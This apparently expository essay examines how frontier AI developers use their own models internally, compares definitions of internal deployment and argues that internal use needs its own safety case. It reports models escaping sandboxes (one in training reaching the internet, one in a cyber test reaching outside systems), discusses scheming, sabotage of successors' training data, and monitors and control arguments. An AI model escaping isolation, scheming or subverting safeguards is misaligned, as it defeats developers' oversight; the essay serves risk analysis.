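# Internal deployment of frontier AI models and the case for giving it its own safety argument

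## Background: safety cases, operating contexts and how developers use their own models

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model for practical work, though writers differ on the term's exact scope. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers now use these models for much of their programming, a growing share of their research and some of their office work. Employees often start using a model before the public can, and some use a version without the public product's refusals and filters. External deployment, the more familiar case, is making a model available to people or organisations outside the developer.

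A developer that releases a model usually gives reasons for thinking it safe enough. Those reasons may not cover the model's work inside the company, because a safety argument may not hold when the setting changes. Engineers were dealing with this problem decades before frontier models existed.

### What a safety case is

Engineers call the formal version of such an argument a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an argument, laid out in a clear structure and backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough in one particular operational context. The British defence definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is similarly limited to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". So a safety case can show, at best, that a system is safe enough for certain people to use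 in a certain way, with certain precautions working.

Buhl and colleagues split a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the conditions a system must meet to count as safe enough. In their illustration, the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are the reasons for concluding that the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports those arguments, and the scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so a developer who only reports following good practice or running the best available tests has not yet made one. The developer must also explain why those results mean that the risk is low enough. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

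The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965. The older approach, common in energy, petrochemicals and transport, was to follow design rules, which gave companies little reason to examine their own hazards. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s damaged trust in that approach. Aviation, defence and makers of self-driving cars later adopted safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety policies. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and critics have long complained that some merely rubber-stamp decisions already made.

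A hypothetical in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* shows how a safety argument depends on its setting. General Motors lets employees drive souped-up pickups in a closed arena, with a geofence that stops the engines from running anywhere else. The arena's manager can reasonably argue that the trucks endanger nobody else, because the public is outside and the trucks cannot get out. If an employee wants to drive one home, the truck is the same, but there are pedestrians and no wall, and the geofence has to be switched off for the engine to run. The manager then needs a new argument about brakes, lights and other people's driving, and the spotless record from the arena offers little support for it.

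A truck's approval for public roads doesn't carry over to the arena either. The approval assumes paved surfaces, speed limits and a standard engine, and a driver in the arena might break all three assumptions.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers write these arguments out in a notation, so that a reviewer can find the weak step. One such notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. For the trucks it might begin like this:

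- Claim: the trucks will not injure anyone outside the arena.
- Argument: a truck can injure outsiders only by leaving the arena, and the geofence cuts the engine of any truck that reaches the wall.
- Evidence: in 200 trials, drivers steered at the wall and the engine cut out every time.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step in the safety case. This case has at least two. First, a heavy truck already moving fast could go through the wall even after its engine is cut, which breaks the argument but doesn't cast doubt on the evidence. Second, if the drivers ran their 200 trials in standard pickups, the evidence is about a different vehicle. The manager must answer both, and can do so with a thicker wall and new trials. A general feeling that something may go wrong is not a defeater, because nobody could say what would settle it.

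People leave out the middle line, the argument that connects the claim to the evidence. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in an AI safety case template by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. The omission matters because the argument has to explain why the evidence applies in the setting where the system is used. Suppose a test shows that a public chatbot refuses to write malware. The result is some evidence for the claim about that chatbot, but it gives no support to the same claim about a helpful-only model (a version without the refusals, for use inside the company). A reader who sees only the claim and a test score would have no way to notice this.

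### System boundary and operating context

A safety case's system boundary separates what the case covers from its surroundings. In the arena example, one could draw the boundary around the truck alone, or around the truck, the geofence, the wall and the marshals. The claim above is plausible only with the wider boundary, but anyone who relies on the marshals must then show that the marshals do their job.

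Developers face the same choice when deciding whether a safety case for an AI system should cover its tools, the monitoring software and the people who read the alerts. Buhl and colleagues sketch the scope of a safety case for a hypothetical frontier model. They include the model's training and safeguards, an interface open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

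The operating context is the users, tasks, permissions, oversight and surroundings that a developer's safety claim covers. It can be broad. Buhl and colleagues expect that for frontier models it will often be open-ended use by a very large public, and their sketch assumes such use.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate the live incident, giving it some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, and in about two hours found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. Almost nothing in the free-account sketch applies here, because the user is an employee, the task is to fix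 whatever turns out to be wrong, and the model's permissions include access to live training infrastructure.

### From training to release, and the work in between

A developer first trains a frontier model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it, partly with human feedback, to be useful and to refuse some requests. Evaluation teams test it for dangerous capabilities, often in helpful-only form, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Around this time, other employees start using it for their jobs. Anthropic marks this stage on its charts, where Claude Mythos Preview appears first with the label "internal access" and then without it. The developer may later release the model, while employees continue to use it internally.

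Developers sometimes reverse a deployment. OpenAI withdrew one unreleased model over safety concerns and, Transformer reports, later resumed using it internally with better safeguards.

This order of events gives some force to a criticism that Feakins and colleagues make of AI safety cases in general. In older industries, a safety case develops with the system from the first design to decommissioning. AI safety cases mostly focus on the decision to deploy, and rely on the developer having found no problems by then. If that deployment is the public release, the model may have been writing the company's code for some time before anyone finishes the safety case.

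Writing code is the largest known internal use of models, but the other uses matter just as much for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents (models connected to tools so they can carry out many steps of a task by themselves) worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. This took the agents 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude also generates and processes training data, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's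 stock-market listing.

Anthropic also uses Claude for checking. An automated Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge, and another Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded. The prospectus also lists evaluations and safety audits. So part of the evidence that would go into a safety case for the next model comes from the current one, and a developer that draws its system boundary around only the new model leaves the current model out.

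Operations are perhaps the easiest use to overlook. According to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's lawyers process more contracts and its accounts payable staff process more invoices with Claude's help. Managers and other people outside engineering now write and deploy code as well, so the users are not only specialists.

### How much developers use their own models

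The most detailed public numbers are those Anthropic has published about itself. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, but does not give the starting share.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, against low single digits before February 2025. This is a count of lines: Anthropic takes the lines that reach production and works out what share it can attribute to Claude. The company calls the result conservative, because its attribution has gaps and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed either. (Its leaders had been giving 90% or more in public, but they were including scripts and experimental code.)

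According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company does not define "contributions", which could mean lines, edits or bundles of changes. Nor does the company make clear how much of the code reaches production without human edits. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore be partly due to a change in what was measured.

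Code volume has grown much faster than share. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard reports that the average per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though a few very heavy users could pull that average up. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, and this must be even more true of the later figure. The prospectus also values internal use at the rates Anthropic charges its customers. By that measure, the monthly value passed the company's personnel costs (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

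Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, citing figures the company published in September. The count omits any agents running elsewhere in the company. It is also a poor guide to the amount of work, because one agent can delegate to others, so a single task may involve many agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in the same month. If both numbers cover the same agents, each of the 30,000 made a decision at least every 80 seconds or so on average.

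In the same release, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no person involved. "Leads" is AL4, which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February, according to Mint, or from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Claude can write nearly all the code but lead only a quarter of the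 research because code it writes under an engineer's close direction belongs at AL3.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. According to Infobae, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that third parties have not independently verified several of its operating metrics, and the 90% figure comes from the same internal records. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The finding does not cover how many agents run or what they are allowed to access. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence, partly, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, to avoid giving other developers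 a roadmap for going faster.

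## What counts as internal deployment

Anyone checking figures like these has to decide which uses of a model to count, and the four main definitions of internal deployment differ on this. All four include an employee using an unreleased model to write the company's code, but they differ on training runs, tests, contractors and models that the public can also use. These differences matter for safety as well as for record-keeping, because in 2026 OpenAI had one incident during a test and another during a training run.

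### Who can reach the model

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Apollo Research, define internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They adapted this from the phrase "internal deployment for use by the system's developer" in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, adding the word "exclusively".

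The concern behind the definition was that companies would keep their best systems to themselves, perhaps for those systems' whole working lives, because a system that automates AI research could be worth more inside the company than on sale, and because selling it would help competitors. Outsiders would then never get to test it. The definition suits this situation because it counts a system as deployed as soon as the company opens internal access to it, even if hardly anyone has used it yet.

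The definition misses the developer's own use of a model that outsiders also have. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, so it was no longer exclusive to Anthropic. Taken literally, the definition implies that internal deployment ended that day, even if every engineer kept using the model exactly as before.

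Stix and colleagues define an AI "system" as the model together with components such as its prompts and the databases it draws on. A public model connected to a company's private data might then be a separate system that only the company can use. But this reading depends heavily on the word "system", and other writers have taken the definition to be about models.

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, avoid the problem by widening the definition of internal use. They include unreleased models and the developer's own versions of released ones, if those versions have enhanced capabilities, expanded access or fewer safety filters. They were drafting a template for risk reports that would suit regulators in California, New York and the EU, and they wanted each report to focus on the risk that internal use adds to the risk from public products. They see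 little additional risk when employees have exactly what customers have.

Their test for which systems need a report is narrower than the definition. A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released to the public. This can happen because the system is more capable, has fewer safety and oversight features, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Adding a single tool doesn't by itself bring a system into scope.

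Suppose a developer connects a released model to the training cluster and leaves its filters on. This counts as internal use because the model now has expanded access. But its capabilities, filters and training are the same as the public version's, so a developer working from the three examples could decide that no new report is due. The developer would then never reach the next question in the procedure, which includes whether the model has more opportunity to do harm. Delaney and colleagues surely don't want this, since privileged access to sensitive systems is their first reason for worrying about internal models. The general wording ("higher risk") would let a careful developer conclude that a report is due, but the examples need a fourth entry, on permissions.

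The comparison with public products has another odd effect. A developer can take an internal system out of scope by releasing something riskier.

### What the model does, and at what stage

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model deployed within a laboratory for "privileged tasks", regardless of who else has access to it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure.

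They chose this because regulators and the public want to know how much autonomy a model has inside the company and what controls apply to it, and these questions are the same whether or not customers can use the model. They suggest a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use, or nearly so. Outsiders also struggle to judge what an unreleased model can do, and therefore what a thief could do with it.

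OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes work that this definition covers. The company estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involved launching them. These tasks are clearly privileged, and they would count as internal deployment even if the agents ran on a model already on sale.

Work unrelated to building AI is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that failed in new ways during limited internal use, after which the company paused access. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the model's work included mathematics, and OpenAI credits the model with leading to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Disproving a conjecture doesn't shape OpenAI's infrastructure,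 so if the company had reserved the model for mathematics, the definition would not have covered the model or its failures.

Charnock and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that developers are very likely to use unreleased models for privileged tasks too. That is probably true of most frontier models, but it is a prediction, and the definition fails for any model that developers don't use this way. An agent that pays invoices could also do real damage without being involved in AI research. So could an employee who asks a helpful-only model for advice on making a weapon, which would not count as a privileged task.

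OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, models stay in sandboxes (computing environments isolated from the company's other systems and the internet). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to more of the internet, to Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI separates the stages because it relies on different safeguards before and after a model enters internal deployment.

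OpenAI has a system called Control Room for halting research jobs, which include reinforcement learning experiments, evaluations and data processing, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A model that writes training data may therefore belong to the research stage at OpenAI but count as internally deployed under Charnock and colleagues' definition.

The main advantage of OpenAI's scheme is that it covers training and testing. Its weakness is that a model can be at several stages at once. For example, customers may be using the released version while employees use the same model with wider permissions and researchers train it further. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning a stage to each use. If it assigns a single stage to the model, internal use after release is counted as "external deployment".

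### Eight hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to borderline cases. "In" means the case counts as internal deployment, and "open" means the definition's wording supports either answer.

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning run with tool access | Probably out | Open | Probably out | Out (research) |
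| Capability test of an unreleased model in a sandbox | Probably out | In | Out for the model under test, in for a model that runs the test | Out (research) |
| Employee using the ordinary public product | Out | Out | In for privileged tasks | Open |
| Helpful-only model lent to a few researchers | In | In | In if they use it for evaluations or safety research | Out in a sandbox, in once it has wider access for practical work |
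| Contractors using an unreleased model | Open | In | In for privileged tasks | Open |
| Developer's own use of a model that selected partners also have | Out | In | In for privileged tasks | In |
| Unreleased model used across a parent company | Probably in | In | Out for most of the parent's staff | Open |
| Model that monitors other models | In if only the developer has it | In if unreleased, but often needs no report | Probably in | Open |

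In a reinforcement learning run, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the model has tools, it takes real actions during these attempts, such as running code and sending requests over a network. Nobody has asked for the work, so it seems wrong to call this use of the model, yet the model can do much of what an employee's agent can. In September a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network isolation and reached the internet, IT之家 reports. Charnock and colleagues probably don't mean to count every reinforcement learning run as an internal deployment, though one could argue that every run qualifies as a privileged task because the model's attempts are training data for itself.

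The definitions differ most on whether testing a model in a sandbox counts as internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues write that companies deploy their best models internally "for weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation, and iteration", so they treat testing as part of internal deployment. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before internal use begins, which treats testing as an earlier stage. This fits poorly with their own definition, because the company's testers belong to the developing organisation and already have access. For Charnock and colleagues, the answer depends on the model's role. A model that grades another model's answers counts, because evaluation is on their list, but the model being graded does not, because it is only the subject of the test.

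Delaney and colleagues treat anyone with privileged access as a possible insider threat, whether or not they are employees, so contractors are easy to include. They are harder to fit into Apollo Research's definition, which requires a model to be available exclusively to its developer. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo's access will extend to some unreleased models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Read strictly, Apollo's definition would no longer count those models as internally deployed once its own staff had access to them.

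That result is unacceptable. Treating the assessors as temporary members of the organisation would avoid it, but if "exclusively" means "to whomever the developer lets in", the definition also covers the cybersecurity partners with access to Mythos Preview. The assessors work inside OpenAI on OpenAI's own models, while the partners use Mythos Preview for their own security work, and the definition doesn't account for that difference.

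When an AI developer has a parent company, what counts as internal depends on how large an "organisation" can be. Stix and colleagues evidently accept a very large one, since they give the example of TestGen-LLM, a tool that Meta used internally to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook. The privileged-task definition excludes most of that work, because tests for Instagram do little to shape AI research. This exclusion seems right if the worry is that a model will interfere with its successors, but wrong if the worry is how many people can misuse an unreleased model.

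Monitors need different treatment because a weak monitor can be dangerous. Stix and colleagues exclude small, specialised systems from their report because they are less likely to pose severe risks, but they name control monitors among the exceptions. Under Delaney and colleagues' scope test, a developer would often file nothing about a monitor, because it is often an older, weaker model that is no riskier than the public product. Yet if the monitor misses things, the safety argument for the model it watches fails. It makes more sense to count the monitor as part of the deployment it guards than to ask whether it is deployed in its own right.

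### What turns on the choice

A developer might argue that its newest model is safe for staff to use because no serious incident has occurred during internal deployment. Whether that evidence is true can depend on how internal deployment is defined. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. After an event like that, the developer's evidence would still be true under OpenAI's classification, which treats the event as research, but false under that of Delaney and colleagues, who count it as internal deployment.

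The argument in this example is flawed, although the developer has not lied and its incident log may be accurate. It infers "the model is safe for staff" from "nothing went wrong in internal deployment", which assumes that the model's behavior in tests is irrelevant. A reviewer who knew about the test could raise it as a defeater, but nobody could learn about it from the log.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo makes a similar division. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not reward subversion, that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The four claims make sense together, because the claim about evaluations should cover attempts that the claim about internal use leaves out. But the claim about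 internal use could mislead if someone later quotes it by itself, because it could be true of a model that had tried to subvert its safeguards in every test.

The label can also determine what a developer has to do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" capability level needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model at the higher "Critical" level also needed them during development, regardless of any plans to deploy it. Whether a High model needed safeguards for a particular activity therefore depended largely on whether that activity counted as deployment. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

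OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, addresses the research stage by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But these guidelines cover only that kind of training and not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. If one document covers training and another covers internal use, an event could be left out of both on the assumption that the other covers it. A capability test is the event most likely to be left out this way.

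OpenAI's monitoring rules show one way to avoid this problem. Until the summer, the company concentrated on high-risk internal deployments and frontier training runs, and a test may be neither. After the July incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. From 7 August it extended the rule to everything that its Astra model does with tools. For Astra, at least, OpenAI does not have to decide whether an activity is "deployment" before monitoring it. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses, so a developer has a reason to prefer a narrower definition.

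### What a workable definition needs

Charnock and colleagues are right that a model's internal deployment shouldn't end when the company releases it to the public, because the release doesn't change the employees, permissions or company systems involved. The definition should therefore apply to each use of a model rather than to the model as a whole. One model can then be in training, in internal use and on sale at the same time, with a separate safety argument for each.

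A definition of internal deployment has to consider the model's permissions, because the same model poses a different risk when it can change training code. It also has to consider the user's position, and payroll status is a poor guide to that. Use by contractors, embedded assessors and staff of a parent company counts as internal if it is on the developer's systems and under the developer's control. A partner's use of the model for its own business doesn't count, though the developer's own use of that model still does.

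OpenAI distinguishes practical work, which is done for its result, such as merged code or a paid invoice, from research, where training and testing are meant to change or measure the model. The distinction is worth keeping because the two need different safety arguments. A sandbox that suits a test would make most practical work impossible. But limiting "internal deployment" to practical work leaves out some activities that are just as dangerous, so a developer who uses the narrower term needs a named category for the rest, and an incident in either category has to count as evidence in both arguments.

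Internal deployment might then be defined as any use of a model for practical work by its developer, or by people working under the developer's control, whether or not others can also use the model. This includes using a model for mathematics or invoices, which the privileged-task definition leaves out, and engineers' use of their company's public product, which the word "exclusively" rules out.

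It also covers a lawyer tidying up an email with the ordinary chatbot, which doesn't need a new safety argument. Delaney and colleagues' comparison with the public product works well as an exemption. If a use involves the same capabilities, filters and permissions that a customer gets, the public product's safety argument can cover it, unless the task is privileged. Developers need to keep a running total of small additions to permissions, because a developer that adds one tool a week will have a very different system by the end of the year, even if no single change seemed worth reporting.

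## The argument for a separate safety argument, premise by premise

The lawyer's email is an easy exemption because nothing has changed that the public product's safety argument relies on. For most other internal uses, something has. The case for giving those uses a safety argument of their own runs as follows:

1. A safety argument supports its claim only for the context it states.
2. Internal use differs from public use in features on which the argument for release depends.
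3. Some of these differences raise the risk.
4. The resulting harm could be severe, and could come before release or without it.

Therefore an argument for releasing a model does not justify using it internally.

The first premise comes from safety engineering, and the other three mostly from people who study AI companies.

### From METR's essay to 2026

METR's January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, already makes most of the argument. It criticises developers' safety policies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, for concentrating on testing models before public release. That approach makes sense for products such as cars, which are crash-tested before sale, when the main risk is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it. Even before release, someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or an agent may pursue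 aims that nobody gave it. METR therefore asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

The essay is mainly about when to test. It doesn't discuss safety cases, or whether a test designed for the public product suits an internal one. Stix and colleagues came closer to that question in April 2025, when they looked separately at the system, who has privileged access to it and the privileged work it does, and explained how each could differ from public deployment. They admitted that some of this was speculation, since there was no public evidence about what internal systems could reach.

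Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, added the worry that an internal model could corrupt the development of later ones. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that American and European rules still dealt mainly with systems for external users. In April, Delaney and colleagues explicitly asked for a safety argument. They proposed that whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a report on why that is safe. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published the same month, still equates deployment decisions with releasing a system.

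By November, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of the debate, had accepted much of the argument. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, Business Today reports. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and another before release. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a justification for internal use must contain, and whether that use must wait for it.

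### Can a safety argument travel?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an attempt to move a safety argument in the opposite direction, from internal use to a customer's product. Google DeepMind had claimed that scheming (covert pursuit of misaligned aims) could not lead to severe harm in any internal deployment at DeepMind or Google. An application developer, which the paper calls RobotCorp, wanted to use this claim in its own safety case. RobotCorp could make only limited use of it, because the claim was about Google's internal use and the reasoning assumed oversight that DeepMind would provide. The argument also had unresolved defeaters (doubts that could undermine it).

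One could object that some safety arguments hardly depend on context. If a model can't scheme effectively even when nobody is watching, or if its aims are reliably those its developer intended, then scheming is not a danger whether the model is used in an office or in a robot. Such an argument would still satisfy the premise, since it would state a very wide context and support its claim across all of it. But it would make a separate argument about scheming in internal deployment unnecessary, which is a gap in the case for separate arguments.

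For now the gap is theoretical. The paper recommends that developers supply this kind of portable argument, but reports no known example of one based on alignment. It also suggests that DeepMind's "inability" argument is an argument about control, because it depends on oversight. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that rely on a model's lack of capability to fail first as models improve.

A related objection is that a developer could cover both settings with one safety case organised by type of harm. Delaney and colleagues' template could be used this way. For both AI misbehaviour and insider threats, it addresses means (whether the model or employee could do the harm), motive (whether they would) and opportunity (whether access and monitoring would allow it). Much of the evidence on means and motive is about the model itself. For example, an experiment that gives a model an apparently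 unmonitored chance to misbehave is relevant wherever people use that model, and reporting it twice would be wasteful.

This is a good objection to writing two complete safety cases, but it doesn't justify reusing the part about opportunity, since permissions and monitoring differ between the settings. Sometimes even the evidence about the model doesn't carry over. For example, tests of refusals don't apply to an internal version that lacks those refusals. A single document can cover both settings if it treats them separately wherever the answers differ.

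### What is different inside the company

An employee's agent may be able to read and change the developer's own code and run the result, while a customer's agent can usually reach only what the customer connects to it. Stix and colleagues separate these permissions into reading, writing and executing, and are most concerned about a system that has all three over its own training or oversight. Their speculation has since proved at least partly right, as OpenAI lets employees connect internal models to its code and infrastructure. According to IT之家, OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk.

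Access also seems to grow as models improve. Anthropic came to use Claude Mythos Preview "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models because it had proved so reliable, according to a passage from its system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) reproduced in *claude mythos preview system card*. Anthropic also recognises that users have a natural incentive to oversee more capable models less closely (*excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). So good experience with a model can lead a developer to give it more access and less oversight, which changes the conditions in which that experience is used as evidence.

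People disagree about how much access is necessary. The blog post *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI engineers will need roughly the same wide-ranging access as human engineers. A commenter replies that a company could probably get 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access. Neither gives data. If the commenter is right, developers can make this difference much smaller, but they would still have to show that they had.

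METR points out that a developer can end the risk of misuse by stopping internal use, but someone could still steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Delaney and colleagues think that an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a public one, and may be harder. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) counters that an internal model is more worth stealing, because a rival who wants to catch up needs the newest model. Both may be right, but the risk of theft by outsiders comes from possessing the model, so the developer needs a security argument about it even if nobody uses the model. Internal use adds the risk from employees and agents who may already have a route to the weights.

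The simplest difference is that helpful-only versions lack filters. Developers have legitimate uses for these versions. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial to measure how much a helpful-only Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. Stix and colleagues worry that weaker safeguards will spread beyond these uses, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company has less commercial reason to protect its staff than its customers.

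A model deployed internally can also affect later models. It may write its successor's training data or the tests the successor has to pass, and Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage there could compound and be hard to detect. An argument about what the public might do with a chatbot does not need to cover this risk. Release can affect later models too, since other companies can use a public model for their own research. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of release. But this would affect other companies' models, so the developer still has to examine its own training process separately.

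Finally, outsiders see less of internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), one developer answered that outside safety tests were finished only after broad internal deployment. OpenAI has since gone further than most proposals of that time. ITPro reports that its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire allow access to unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. A lack of outside scrutiny makes mistakes in the developer's safety argument more likely to go unnoticed, though it doesn't make the model itself more dangerous. The risk of missing a mistake matters most when nobody outside the developer has used the model.

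### How far ahead internal models are

When employees start using a new model, the developer's latest safety argument for release usually covers an older, weaker model. If that argument relied on the older model being unable to do something dangerous, it may not hold for the new model, even on the first day of internal use. How long this lasts depends on how long the developer uses the model internally before releasing it, and there are only a few public figures for that.

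| Model | Time inside before outsiders had it | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 6 months | Internal use and safety testing, up to public release |
| Voice Engine | More than a year | From a finished prototype in late 2022 to availability in early 2024 |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | METR had access for three weeks before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, selected partners | 42 days | From internal access on 24 February 2026 to the announcement on 7 April |
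| Claude Mythos Preview, general public | More than 4 months | Still unreleased about four months after internal access began |

Delaney and colleagues report the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Stix and colleagues report those for GPT-4 and Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model. The last row comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026.

The three-week figure for GPT-5 can't be compared with GPT-4's six months to show that internal periods have become shorter. Delaney and colleagues' main text cites three weeks of testing by contractors as a sign of such a trend, but they explain in a footnote that OpenAI's document only gives how long METR had access before release, and that internal testing may have lasted longer. Employees could have been using GPT-5 for months before METR received it. Three weeks is at best a minimum for the internal period, and even that assumes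 that staff had the model as early as METR did.

Mythos Preview doesn't show a clear trend either. Its internal period was much shorter than GPT-4's if one counts until selected partners got access, but may not have been if one counts until general release. The date of partner access probably matters less for the safety of internal use than it seems, because a few cybersecurity partners can find some faults but can't provide the variety of experience that comes with public use.

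Time is also an imperfect measure of a lead in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" in Mythos Preview's scores on many benchmarks, so six weeks with that model may have meant a larger lead than six months with some earlier one. Releasing one model also doesn't necessarily close the gap. According to AI Frontiers, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model with gold-medal-level performance in a leading mathematics competition and did not plan to release it for months. In November 2026, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed claims, made to Axios by unnamed employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, that their next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. No public benchmark shows the size of that lead.

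### Few employees and many customers

Some differences make internal use safer, and one could argue that they outweigh the differences that make it riskier. There are few employees, the company has vetted them, and it can log what they do. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* accepts part of this, although its author is worried about internal use. There are fewer insiders than users, and insiders have fewer chances to probe a company's defences because the company can fire them or have them arrested.

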